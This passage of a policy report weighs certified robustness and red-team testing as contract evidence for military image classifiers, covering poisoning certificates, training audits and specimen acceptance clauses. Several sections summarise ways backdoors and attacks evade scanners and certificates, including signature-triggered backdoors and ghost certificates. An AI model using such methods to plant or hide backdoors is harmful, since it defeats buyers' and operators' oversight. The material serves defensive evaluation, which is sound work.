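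On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, this raised certified accuracy against ten insertions or deletions from 46.44 to 50.31 percent without lowering accuracy on clean data, but it required 1,600 models instead of 50. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that better voting schemes can't add much. If its conjecture holds, both methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, as long as their models learn from as few examples as possible.

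Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the training data and has the models vote on each prediction. If each model trains on 100 draws from 60,000 examples, of which an attacker has altered 100, about 85 percent of the models see no altered example. The attack can then change at most about 15 percent of the votes, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than 31 percentage points. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) derives a tight version of this limit and reports 91.1 percent certified accuracy on MNIST with 100 examples modified, deleted or inserted.

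Whether DPA or bagging gives the stronger guarantee depends on the attack. Against 100 insertions or deletions on MNIST, DPA with 1,200 models reaches 92.11 percent, slightly above bagging. Against 100 altered examples, each of which counts twice, DPA reaches 86.45 percent, below bagging. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues credit DPA with more than 46 percent against ten insertions and about 34 percent against 20, compared with less than 40 and 25 percent for bagging. But the two DPA figures come from different ensembles, and the 50-model ensemble that certifies 46 percent against ten insertions certifies only 19 percent against 20.

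All these percentages are calculated as if the attacker could choose a different set of poisoned examples for each test image. A real attacker must use one set for all the images. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many predictions a single set can change. For one poisoned example and 50 DPA models on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that this method raises the guaranteed accuracy only from 67.85 to 68.79 percent. A buyer worried about an enemy who wants to hide one particular vehicle should keep the stricter per-image figure, because that enemy can choose the whole set with that vehicle in mind.

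*RAB* (2020) applies smoothing to the training data. It makes many noisy copies of the entire training set, trains a model on each and takes a vote of their predictions. The certificate holds only if the total ℓ2 size of the changes across all training images stays within a bound, which allows very little change per image on average. Levine and Feizi point out that for 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens, the largest certificate reported covered a change of two pixels.

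Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine this noise with bagging. If an attacker changes 260 of those images, or 2 percent, by an ℓ2 distance of 1 each, the total change is √260, or about 16, and RAB needs enough noise to mask all of it. A bag of 100 images contains about two of the poisoned ones, for a total change of about 1.4, so the combined method needs much less noise. In their tests, RAB's certified accuracy fell to zero once the attacker had poisoned more than about 0.5 percent of the images, while the combined method's certified accuracy stayed above 45 percent with 2 percent of the images poisoned.

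That is a clear improvement on RAB, but it is not yet a useful guarantee. With two classes of similar size, a classifier that always answers "one" has a certified accuracy of about 50 percent. The trigger in this test was also tiny, since an ℓ2 change of 1 is equivalent to turning one pixel from black to white. The benefit of limiting the size of each change faded quickly as the limit grew. On the full MNIST set, the certificate for changes of size 2 was nearly the same as for plain bagging, which allows changes of any size. The experiments used 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

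### Following the training run

In a 2024 paper, Sosnin and colleagues describe a method that lets the buyer field a single network instead of an ensemble. They apply bound propagation to training itself, keeping a lowest and highest possible value for every parameter. At each step, they bound the gradient of each example, assume the worst n examples in the batch are poisoned, and widen each parameter's range accordingly. At the end, they check whether any parameters within the final ranges could change the predicted label. The calculation typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

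The ranges widen quickly. Suppose one example in each batch of 100 may be poisoned, the developer clips gradient values to between −1 and 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The poisoned example can shift a parameter by up to 0.002 per step, or up to 2 over 1,000 steps, not counting the effect of early shifts on later gradients. The method therefore needs large batches and short training to give useful results, and it works better with two classes than with many. In a comparison on MNIST with flipped labels, it never beat DPA.

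The method can give some guarantee on larger tasks if most of the network stays fixed. Sosnin and colleagues took a model that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans and retrained its final layers to cover a new disease, using batches of 6,000 scans. When about 600 scans per batch were allowed to be mislabelled, the certified accuracy fell to that of the model before retraining. Backdoors were harder to rule out. Even with no poisoning, the certified accuracy fell below 50 percent when a trigger could change each pixel value by 0.009, or about two grey levels. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends the framework to differential privacy and to unlearning, the removal of chosen examples' influence from a trained model.

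Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) compute exact guarantees in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*. They write the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimization problem, whose solution is the worst possible attack. This worked for models with a single linear layer and at most 320 training examples. On a set of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when five or fewer labels were flipped. The earlier, looser methods guaranteed an accuracy of zero in all of these tests, so the exact method is a real improvement, but it is still far from working on an image classifier.

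### When the contractor is the threat

All of these proofs treat training as a known procedure that turns a data set into a model. Sosnin and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who knows everything about the training but can influence only the data, and their guarantee holds for one random seed. *RPP* (2026), which describes a certified detector of poisoned examples, also covers malicious data providers and excludes attackers who manipulate the model.

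A contractor can tamper with much more than a data supplier can. It could train on data it never declared, edit the weights afterwards or deliver a different network, and a certificate calculated from the declared data would look the same. The guarantee therefore protects an honest contractor and its customer against a supplier's tampered data, but it doesn't protect the customer against a dishonest contractor.

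A pretrained base model creates the same gap even if the contractor is honest. If 1,000 DPA models all start from one downloaded network, a backdoor in that network can change all 1,000 votes. Some of the best published figures depend on a shared component like this. Levine and Feizi certify half of CIFAR-10 test images against 392 flipped labels, with 89.02 percent accuracy on clean data. However, all their models use one feature extractor trained on images that the proof assumes are clean. The retinal-scan guarantee similarly covers only the final layers.

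The government can close much of the gap by training the model itself and fielding that model. The contractor then supplies data and code, which the government has to inspect, and never handles the final weights. This requires access to the training data, which test organisations should seek under the DoD manual. The approach is practical for a small classifier, but few laboratories could retrain a large base model.

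DPA can be checked with less computation, because each of its models is a separate, repeatable training run. Suppose the contractor delivers 1,000 models, and a government laboratory picks 50 at random and retrains them from the declared data. To overturn a vote of 620 to 300, the contractor would have had to tamper with at least 160 models, and the chance that none of them is among the 50 is about 1 in 8,000. If all 50 retrained models match the delivered ones, the laboratory can be 95 percent confident that the contractor tampered with fewer than about 60. Even with that much tampering, the result of the vote would still hold against about 100 insertions or deletions by a data supplier. The weights match exactly only if the laboratory uses the same software and the same kind of processor, since rounding differs between machines.

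For a single large model, the contractor can keep a training log with the order of the data, the random seeds and regular copies of the weights. The contractor could falsify this log, so someone has to check it. In a proof-of-training scheme, the contractor commits to the log in advance by handing over cryptographic hashes, and the auditor reruns randomly chosen stretches of the training. If the log has 1,000 stretches and the auditor reruns 50, a contractor who falsified 100 of them is almost certain to be caught, but one who falsified a single stretch escapes 95 percent of the time. A single stretch may be enough to insert a backdoor, so the auditor should also look for unusually large jumps in the weights and always rerun the final stretch. Cryptographic proofs can cover every step without revealing the data, but producing them takes far more computation than the training itself.

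Even a perfect proof of training shows only that the stated procedure ran on the stated data. A poisoning certificate depends on that being true, so the two are most useful together.

### What scanners and red teams find

A buyer who receives only a finished model can scan it for backdoors. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 scanner that *RPP* lists among the common approaches, searches for the smallest pattern for each class that makes the model assign most images to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the model may have a backdoor for that class. The scan works best on small, fixed triggers, so an attacker who knows about it can use another kind.

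Trying triggers one by one is impractical. A sticker made of four by four black or white squares, each one pixel wide, has 65,536 possible patterns and fits in 48,841 positions on a 224 by 224 image. Testing every combination on one image at 5 milliseconds a pass would take about six months. A contractor can also design a backdoor that makes the search infeasible. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 how to build one that activates only when the input contains a valid digital signature, so finding a trigger by querying the model would require forging the signature. Using such a trigger would require exact control of the pixel values, which an enemy who paints a pattern on an object does not have but one with access to the data link might.

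Szász and colleagues designed their precision backdoor to defeat verification, and it escaped all ten verifier set-ups. Because of that design, and because verifiers are not backdoor scanners, the result doesn't give a miss rate for more ordinary backdoors.

A buyer can measure a scanner's miss rate by having a red team plant backdoors in copies of the contractor's model before the scan. If the scanner finds 36 of 40, its miss rate is 10 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 3 to 24 percent. The figure applies only to backdoors like the ones the red team planted. The evaluator also has to scan clean models to measure how often the scanner wrongly flags them. If one delivered model in 100 has a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones, only about 15 percent of the models it flags have a backdoor.

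A red team with access to the training data can look for poison directly, for example by checking for repeated marks or for labels that don't match the picture. This is hardest when the attacker leaves the labels correct, a kind of attack the National Academies call particularly insidious. Run-time monitors that check for a drop in overall performance may also miss a backdoor, since one that hides a single type of launcher on one day of a war may barely change the average.

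## Is a guarantee under an unrealistic threat model worth contracting for?

Most certificates cover changes to pixel values that an enemy with a paintbrush could not make and that an enemy inside the data link could easily exceed. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, argue that such guarantees are still valuable, while conceding that their practical impact is unclear and that few developers have adopted them. Several of these researchers build Lipschitz-constrained networks, the method they recommend. Their case has three main premises:

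- resistance to small ℓp changes is a minimum requirement for a model in a security-critical role;
- certificates end the cycle of broken defences within their scope;
- accuracy, robustness and cheap certification do not inherently conflict, and the costs are falling.

### A minimum requirement

An invisible change to an image has no meaning, so a model that changes its label in response is relying on something other than the object. Mangal and colleagues compare this to a classifier that recognises dogs by their tennis balls and so calls a cat with a ball a dog. They accept that ℓp distance is a crude measure of whether two images look alike, but doubt that anyone can define a better general measure for use in a proof. If a second network judged the similarity, an attacker could fool both networks at once.

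Resistance to small ℓp changes is a minimum test only if the enemy can make such changes. An intruder who can edit any pixel by ten brightness steps can also edit it by one, so a model that fails at one step also fails against that intruder. An enemy who can only paint vehicles cannot set individual pixel values, so a model could fail the ℓp test and still withstand every paint scheme that this enemy can produce. The ℓp test is therefore a minimum test for systems whose images an enemy can edit, for example through a data link, a compromised archive or pictures planted on public websites.

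### Broken defences and falling costs

The second premise is the most secure. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, but no new attack within the stated limit can break a correct certificate. Mangal and colleagues prove that a model's accuracy under any norm-bounded attack is at least its certified accuracy, provided that images with different true labels are at least twice the radius apart and no permitted change alters an image's true label. Both conditions are reasonable at the tiny radii that current methods certify.

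They cite a 2023 result by Klas Leino, one of the group, on whether a guarantee requires a trade-off. If differently labelled images are far enough apart, some function classifies them all correctly, and dividing its margin by its Lipschitz constant gives the exact distance to the boundary. The trade-off is therefore avoidable in principle, but the result does not show that training can find such a function. They acknowledge that approximating the function takes a larger network than robustness alone would require.

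Lipschitz-constrained networks now certify more images, and Zargarbashi and colleagues have reduced the computation that smoothing requires by accepting a guarantee that holds only on average. However, the CIFAR-10 network certified at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 still labels only 57 percent of unattacked images correctly.

### Attackers who need not be subtle

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) finds no compelling example of a real system whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes. It sorts attackers by the limits they face. The civilian examples below come from the paper, and the last column adds possible military equivalents.

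| Limit on the attacker | Civilian example | Possible military case |
|---|---|---|
| The change must be undetectable | None found | Editing an image that an analyst compares by eye with the original |
| The content must survive | Pirated broadcast of a boxing match | Reposting a propaganda video that a filter blocks |
| The input must not look suspicious | Voicemail with a hidden command for a voice assistant | Disguising a launcher as a civilian lorry |
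| The input must do its job | Spam or malware | Painting a launcher that still has to fire |
| No limit | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition | Feeding false images to a captured drone |

A subtle change may help an attacker without being necessary. In the paper's best-known example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which works in any light and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Similarly, an enemy could use a tarpaulin to hide a vehicle from a classifier.

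Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for the model to make an ordinary mistake. A defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered images makes this attack succeed more often. Against the certified network with 57 percent accuracy, it would succeed on 43 percent of images.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, partly disagrees. He argues that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can easily find them, repeat them and use them against other models. He recommends weighting accuracy with and without an attack by how often the system will face one. In an example the paper reproduces, an adversarially trained model is better than an undefended one only if attackers who keep to the assumed limits are present at least 7.1 percent of the time.

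A buyer can apply this test to certificates. Suppose an undefended model labels 95 percent of ordinary images correctly and no attacked ones. If attackers alter a share q of the images, a certified model with ordinary accuracy c and certified accuracy s is guaranteed to do better once

c(1 − q) + sq > 0.95(1 − q).

The network certified at 8/255, with c = 0.572 and s = 0.355, is worth using only if attackers alter more than 52 percent of all images. For LipNeXt at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, with c = 0.927 and s = 0.817, the threshold is about 3 percent. A certificate that lowers accuracy by two points can be worth having against a rare attack, but one that lowers it by 38 points seldom is. Both calculations assume that every attacker stays within the certified limit. If attackers make larger changes, the buyer may lose accuracy without gaining anything.

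The network certified at 8/255 compares even less well with the best attack-tested model. It would be the better choice only if attacks were common and a new attack reduced that model's robust accuracy from 73.71 percent to below 35.5 percent.

### Does a certificate reveal an attack?

Cullen and colleagues, who include Paul Montague of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, argue as part of their "security theater" criticism that a certificate cannot be used to distinguish a clean input from an attacked one. Mangal and colleagues appear to prove the opposite. Their theorem states that if a system certifies each input before labeling it, any input that receives a label "is not an adversarial example".

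Both claims are correct because they concern different questions. Suppose the system receives an image x and certifies that every image within distance ε of x gets the same label. If an attacker made x by changing a clean image by at most ε, the clean image is also within ε of x, so it gets that label too. The certificate therefore shows that no alteration of size ε or less changed the label, though it does not show whether anyone altered the image. Cullen and colleagues also make a concession for attackers who stay within such a bound.

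The argument fails if the attacker went further. For example, images might lie along a line, with the classifier's boundary at 0, "tank" on the positive side and "lorry" on the negative side. The system labels an image only if it can certify a distance of 0.5, and the clean image is a tank at 0.6.

| Size of attack | New position | Label | Certified at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | Tank | No |
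| 0.9 | −0.3 | Lorry | No |
| 1.2 | −0.6 | Lorry | Yes |

To get a wrong label approved, the attacker has to move the image by more than 1.1. In general, if the clean image has a certified radius R, the attacker must move it by more than R + ε, because the two certified regions have different labels and cannot overlap. The check makes the attacker's task only slightly harder, because current radii are small.

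The direction of the change matters when the set of permitted changes is not symmetric. Zargarbashi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who may insert words into a text. Recovering the original from the received message means deleting those words, so the certificate has to cover deletions. A certificate against further insertions would not cover the original message, and the argument above would fail.

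This uncertainty does not affect an acceptance test, because the evaluator has the clean images and their labels. In the field, nobody knows the size of any alteration, and even an attacker who stayed within ε may have started from an image the model already got wrong.

### Large certificates on attacked images

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) tested whether an operator could treat a large certified radius as a sign that a label is trustworthy. The tests altered images by more than the certified radius while keeping the changes hard to notice. For every validation image that a smoothed classifier labelled, the less restricted attack found an altered version that the classifier labelled wrongly. The table gives the average certified radii.

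| Test set | σ | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had larger radii than the unaltered ones at every noise level. On ImageNet, their radii were smaller at the two higher noise levels, although the researchers tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes. A rule based on radius could do harm on CIFAR-10. If the radii at σ = 0.5 roughly followed bell curves with the reported averages and spreads, accepting only labels with a radius above 0.5 would let through about 86 percent of attacked images and 45 percent of unaltered ones.

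Ghiasi and colleagues found the same problem in networks trained for bound propagation. At an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, about 33 percent of attacked images received a certified wrong label, while 28 to 29 percent of unaltered images received a certified correct label. At a limit of 2/255, the paper's text gives the share of attacked images with a certified wrong label as roughly 15 percent, but its table implies about half.

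*Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2026) extends the finding to less visible changes and a stronger defence. It reports imperceptible changes to ImageNet images that produced wrong labels with larger radii than those of the original class. The attack also worked against DensePure, a leading certified defence. Montague is a co-author of this paper too.

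Ghiasi and colleagues point out that the certificates in these attacks are still technically correct, because the label is constant within the stated radius. The results therefore do not lower a certified accuracy measured on clean test images, but they do rule out using the radius in the field as a measure of confidence in the label.

Publishing radii can also help attackers. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) reports that an attack guided by certificates found the smallest adversarial change 74 percent more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10 percent.

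### Do ℓp certificates predict resistance to other attacks?

A certificate would be more valuable if models with large ℓp radii also resisted paint, patches and bad weather. Mangal and colleagues call ℓp robustness the "bedrock" for other kinds, partly because researchers have adapted its methods to changes such as rotation. Adapting the methods does not show that a model certified against pixel changes will also resist rotation. But Mangal and colleagues also cite studies from 2019 and 2020 in which better ℓp robustness improved resistance to other changes.

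Several measurements, however, suggest that ℓp robustness does not carry over to other changes to an image. Gilmer and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier that had withstood many attacks at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. Its accuracy fell to zero when they altered only the background. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six tries. Its developers had used adversarial training, so these results are evidence about ℓp robustness in general, not certificates in particular.

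*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) tested two certified models. The stronger one had certificates for 94.2 percent of the MNIST test set at a limit of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers generated new digits that the models mislabelled, asked people which digits they saw, and concluded that such images can bypass both defences. This proves that a certified model can fail outside its limit, a case the certificate does not cover. To learn whether certification helps against such images, a tester would also have to compare the certified models' failure rate with an ordinary model's.

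In Li and colleagues' ImageNet results, the models for rotation and scaling relied on the same pixel noise as ordinary ℓ2 smoothing, and neither was clearly better than an undefended model under attack.

A certificate that covers one kind of input can also lose much of its value when the attacker can change another kind too. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) studies models that read an image and text together. Certified accuracy fell substantially faster with increasing image radius when the attacker could also change a single token (a word or part of one).

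These results do not justify using an ℓp radius to predict how well a vehicle classifier will perform on camouflaged vehicles. A buyer who cares about camouflage has to test the classifier on them.

### The certificate in an assurance case

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that US defence programmes organise their evidence around explicit claims in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim is true. The top claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. The framework treats hostile inputs as an external cause of risk.

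Suppose a drone's classifier has a certified accuracy of 60 percent at the agreed radius. The supplier has to support every step below to get from that figure to a claim about wrong engagements.

| Step in the argument | Supporting evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The fielded classifier is the one that the evaluator certified | File hashes and repeat tests on the device | Retraining or quantizing after the test |
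| It correctly labels at least 60% of the test images under any change within the radius | Certified accuracy | A bug in the verifier, or an adversarial example within a certified radius |
| The result also holds for images in service | A random sample of operational images | New terrain, a new season or a different sensor |
| Enemy changes stay within the radius | Intelligence and controls on the data link | Paint, netting, a patch or a larger digital change |
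| The remaining errors will not cause wrong engagements too often | Trials with crews and other sensors | Operators who accept labels without checking them |

The certificate supports only the second step. The fourth step is usually the weakest because an enemy chooses the size and kind of the change, and further certification at the same radius cannot strengthen that step.

If the drone photographs a launcher three times, the pictures will be alike and an attacker can alter all of them, so the labeling errors may not be independent. A supplier therefore can't simply cube the 40 percent uncertified share and claim that all three labels will be wrong at most 6.4 percent of the time. The overall figure may also hide poor results on launchers if they are rare in the test set.

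Mangal and colleagues cite formal safety analyses in which a more accurate vision model led to stronger guarantees for the whole system. In practice, models trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were locally robust. These findings suggest how a supplier might connect a certificate to mission safety, but Mangal and colleagues call the link between a robust model and a safe system relatively unexplored.

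Kapusta and colleagues warn about evidence that covers only one speciality. In their example, a cyber team checks a robot for familiar software flaws and a safety board checks its mechanical reliability. Both approve the system, and neither notices that a malicious input could make the robot move dangerously. A buyer who files a certificate as proof of "robustness" could make the same mistake.

A certificate is worth paying for if an enemy could edit the system's images, the certified radius covers edits that would matter, and the loss of accuracy on unaltered images is small. If the system faces only physical deception, field trials would provide more useful evidence for the same money, as would a patch certificate if the expected threat is a patch.

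### Is false confidence real?

Critics of certification worry most about what people will conclude from it. *Et Tu Certifications* warns that presenting these techniques as protection against adversarial examples could give users unfamiliar with them a false sense of security, and Cullen and colleagues develop the same concern. Both papers argue that this risk exists but do not measure it. The attack experiments show that a person who trusted every certificate would make mistakes, but they do not show how many people would trust one. Certified defences were also rare in production systems when Mangal and colleagues wrote in 2023, so few operators could have relied on them too much.

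An armed force could measure how much false confidence a certificate gives its acquisition officers. It could randomly assign officers to two groups, give both the same accuracy figures and red-team results for a vehicle classifier, and show one group an ℓ2 certificate as well. Each officer would estimate the chance that painted camouflage fools the system. The certificate has no bearing on paint, so if the group that saw it gave lower estimates on average, the difference would directly measure their false confidence.

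## How could a contract use both kinds of evidence?

An evaluator cannot measure compliance with a clause that says only "the classifier must resist adversarial attack". *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) says a robustness claim has to name the system or component, the behaviour that must hold, the pass mark and the test conditions. Defence buyers often fail to meet this standard. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists requirements that are too broad, incomplete or untestable among the difficulties of testing autonomous systems. It recommends both formal verification and adversarial testing, so a programme that follows it can use both.

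Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81 percent of the ratings expressed agreement, and the practitioners' comments led to one more requirement, on outside components and supply chains. The researchers have not yet tried the list in real audits, so the survey does not show that an audit built on it would catch a weak model.

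### What an acceptance criterion needs

| Need | Certified accuracy | Attack results |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | High, if the laboratory has the same model, images and settings | High for automated attacks, low for attacks that a team invents |
| Clear pass mark | A share of images at a stated norm and radius | A share of images under a stated limit and amount of effort |
| Resistance to gaming | Hidden gradients do not help, but a supplier can sacrifice ordinary accuracy | A supplier can hide gradients or tune the model against a named attack |
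| Relevance to the mission | Limited to changes that someone can define mathematically | Any threat that testers can stage |
| Cost | Mostly computing time | Mostly skilled staff and field trials |
| Access to the model | Many queries for smoothing, weights for bound propagation | Possible with any access, but limited access can hide failures |

The reason to ask for certificates is that ordinary testing has limits. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Testers of an aircraft can try a few speeds and altitudes and estimate what happens in between, because its behaviour mostly changes smoothly. A machine-learning model's output can change sharply between two tested inputs, and no theory predicts where. The guidebook therefore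 recommends measuring worst-case performance separately from average performance. It suggests using adversarial searches to find failures between test points and, in some cases, formal methods to compute limits on the worst error.

A certificate covers only images very close to each test image. Suppose two 224 by 224 colour photographs of the same lorry typically differ by a tenth of the brightness range in each colour value of each pixel. They are then about 39 apart in ℓ2 distance, and certificates of radius 0.5 on both would cover less than 3 percent of the straight line between them.

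The Department of Defense considers formal methods more convincing than empirical tests where they apply, partly because others can check the reasoning, and expects them to make some tests unnecessary. But it calls their use on machine learning "largely a research area", and illustrates their scale with a tool that verified a network of 10,000 neurons in 2018. α,β-CROWN has since handled far larger networks, but the department's caution is still justified for most camera-based classifiers.

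Gaming deserves the most attention in a contract, because suppliers respond to what the buyer pays for. The guidebook gives the example of a chemical weapons detector whose maker is rewarded for catching attacks. The maker trains the model to put avoiding misses above almost everything else, and false alarms may rise until soldiers can't use the detector. A bonus for certified accuracy could do similar harm. In the 2019 smoothing results on CIFAR-10, doubling the noise level from 0.25 to 0.5 raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by one point but lowered accuracy without attack by 11 points. A supplier paid only for certified accuracy at that radius would choose the higher noise level despite the lower accuracy without attack.

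A laboratory can certify the test images with little staff time and repeat the process after every software release. An adaptive red team has to study each new defence, so a buyer who updates the model every month may find certification much easier to repeat than expert attacks.

The contract has to include access for testers from the start. Black-box access allows only queries, and white-box access includes the weights. Owotogbe and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access to code, data, documents and the developer's own test results. A red team needs this information to design attacks for a particular defence. The Department of Defense notes that the government sometimes cannot query a model separately from the system around it. Certifying that model is then impractical, and testers can attack it only through the whole system. The guidebook suggests inviting bids with different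 levels of data sharing, so the buyer can compare the price of access with the cost of testing without it.

### A choice between two vendors

Suppose two vendors each offer a vehicle classifier, and an independent evaluator tests both on the same 1,000 images. The red team has full access to each delivered system. The patch success rate is the share of initially correctly classified images that a patch caused the system to mislabel.

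| Result | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without attack | 780 (78%) | 900 (90%) |
| Correct and certified at ℓ2 0.5 | 600 (60%) | 0 |
| Correct after attacks up to ℓ2 0.5 | 680 (68%) | 740 (74%) |
| Patch success rate | 45% | 20% |
| Correct after patch attacks | 429 (43%) | 720 (72%) |

B did better on every measure that came from running the classifiers, and A did better only on certified robust accuracy. A's true robust accuracy on these images at ℓ2 0.5 is between 60 and 68 percent, apart from a small sampling error if the certificates come from smoothing. B's is between 0 and 74 percent, because its network may be one that no current method can certify. The evaluator therefore cannot say which classifier is more robust to changes of this size.

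Even the ranking under attack depends on the measure. The attacks succeeded on 100 of the 780 images that A had labeled correctly, a success rate of 12.8 percent, and on 160 of B's 900, or 17.8 percent. A contract awarded on the basis of the lower attack success rate would go to A, although B still labels 60 more images correctly after the attack.

B would fall below A's guaranteed 600 only if a better attack broke more than 140 of its 740 surviving images, a drop of over 14 points. When Croce and Hein retested published models with AutoAttack, between 16 and 27 percent of them fell more than 14 points below their developers' own figures. B's figure comes from an independent team with full access, so the risk of such a drop should be lower, but nobody can calculate it.

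The buyer can still work out how common such attacks would have to be for A's guarantee to justify its lower ordinary accuracy. If b is B's true accuracy in percent under the best possible attack, and attackers alter a share d of all images within the limit, A is certain to do better when

60d + 78(1 − d) > bd + 90(1 − d), or d > 12/(72 − b).

| B's accuracy under the best attack | Share of images attackers must alter for A to be the safer choice |
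|---|---|
| 0% | More than 17% |
| 30% | More than 29% |
| 50% | More than 55% |
| 60% or more | A's guarantee is never enough |

If the enemy can only paint vehicles or attach patterns to them, B is the better choice on this evidence. The gap in patch results is far too large to be sampling error over the images, but it could depend on the particular patch used. If the team designed one patch on A and reused it on B, the comparison would favour B unfairly. The buyer should ask for patches designed separately against each classifier, and for some physical trials.

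If the enemy can edit images before they reach the classifier, A's certificate matters more, but only if something keeps the edits small. An intruder could make changes much larger than 0.5 that no operator would notice. Attack tests at sizes of 1, 2 and 4 would show whether A keeps any advantage against larger changes. If both classifiers fail at size 2, the money would probably be better spent on securing the data link than on either vendor's robustness.

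A buyer who can run both classifiers could accept a label only when they agree and send every other image to an operator. No change within the limit could then produce a wrong label on the 600 images certified for A, because A's answer would stay correct and B could only agree or cause the image to be sent to the operator. Without an attack, both classifiers are right on at least 680 images, so the operator would see at most 320. The Department of Defense describes a related design, runtime assurance, which switches from a high-performing model to a more dependable one when the first seems unreliable. It warns that such combinations add failure modes, which testers have to check.

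### Specimen clauses

DoD Manual 5000.101 and the guidebook's contracting advice do not call for a certified radius. The Defense Innovation Unit asked for automated red-teaming in its call for a common test system. An unpublished requirement for a radius could exist, because the Department of Defense advises programmes to leave details that would expose weaknesses out of public requests for proposals. The clauses below are therefore invented, and their numbers come from the two-vendor example.

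A certified floor could read:

> The Evaluator will test the delivered classifier on 1,000 images that the Supplier has not seen. The classifier must label at least 750 of them correctly. For at least 600, the Evaluator must also certify that the classifier's label is correct and that no change of ℓ2 size 0.5 or less alters it. The Evaluator measures that size on the original image, with pixel values from 0 to 1. An abstention or a missing certificate counts as a failure.

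The minimum of 750 stops the supplier from sacrificing ordinary accuracy to gain certificates. An annex would fix the sampling settings, including the confidence parameter α. The floor of 600 applies only to these images. If they are a random sample of the images the system will receive in service, 600 passes would give 95 percent confidence that certified accuracy in service is at least about 57 percent. To raise that lower bound to 60 percent, the clause would have to require about 626 passes, and a supplier would need a true certified accuracy of about 65 percent to be fairly sure of meeting it.

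A ceiling on failures under attack could read:

> The red team will receive the classifier's weights, its code and a description of every defence, and will have 20 working days. It may use any attack, including ones it designs for this classifier. The classifier can be accepted only if the red team causes or finds no more than 350 wrong or missing labels among the 1,000 images with changes of ℓ2 size 0.5 or less, and no more than 300 with patches that cover up to 10 percent of the vehicle's visible side. An image counts as a failure if any attempt succeeds.

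This wording counts images that the classifier got wrong before the attack, so a supplier cannot improve its result by excluding them from the denominator. The fixed working time lets the supplier prepare for a definite test, and the freedom to invent attacks makes it harder to tune the model against a known list.

Vendor A would have 320 failures under the small changes and 571 under patches, so it would fail the patch limit. Vendor B would have 260 and 280, so it would pass both attack limits but fail the certified floor. A buyer whose contract included both the patch limit and the certified floor would have to reject both vendors. The Department of Defense wants testers to help shape the early requests for information issued before a programme exists. If buyers asked suppliers at that stage what they can certify, and at what loss of accuracy, they could find requirements that no supplier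 could meet together before these delayed an award.

### Recertification after changes

Official guidance gives programme offices limited help with the question of when to test again. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's process for buying software in frequent releases. They traced an invented AI programme and an ordinary software programme through the planning documents that the rules require. The pathway gave consistent support on cybersecurity, but weak or no direction on training data, tracing a model's history, when to retrain and what to do when performance drifts. Other documents fill some of the gaps, which leaves each office to put the pieces together for itself. The study analysed rules, not real programmes, so some offices may already handle this well. It does suggest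 that a contract should state its own triggers:

> Both results lapse if anyone changes the classifier's weights, numerical precision, processor, image preparation or voting procedure, or if the system moves to a new sensor or region. The attack result also lapses after 12 months, or sooner if a published attack defeats the same kind of defence. The Evaluator will repeat any test whose result has lapsed, using new images, before the system returns to service. The programme manager may waive a test only in writing, with reasons and an end date.

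A new attack can overturn a red team's finding, but it can't invalidate a correct certificate. Using the model in a new region can make both results out of date, because neither figure applies to unfamiliar scenery. The Department of Defense points out that every retraining changes a model's performance by an amount that nobody can generally predict, so the clause makes no exception for small updates. The waiver still leaves room for judgement, since the guidebook also calls for someone to decide which revised models need a fresh review.

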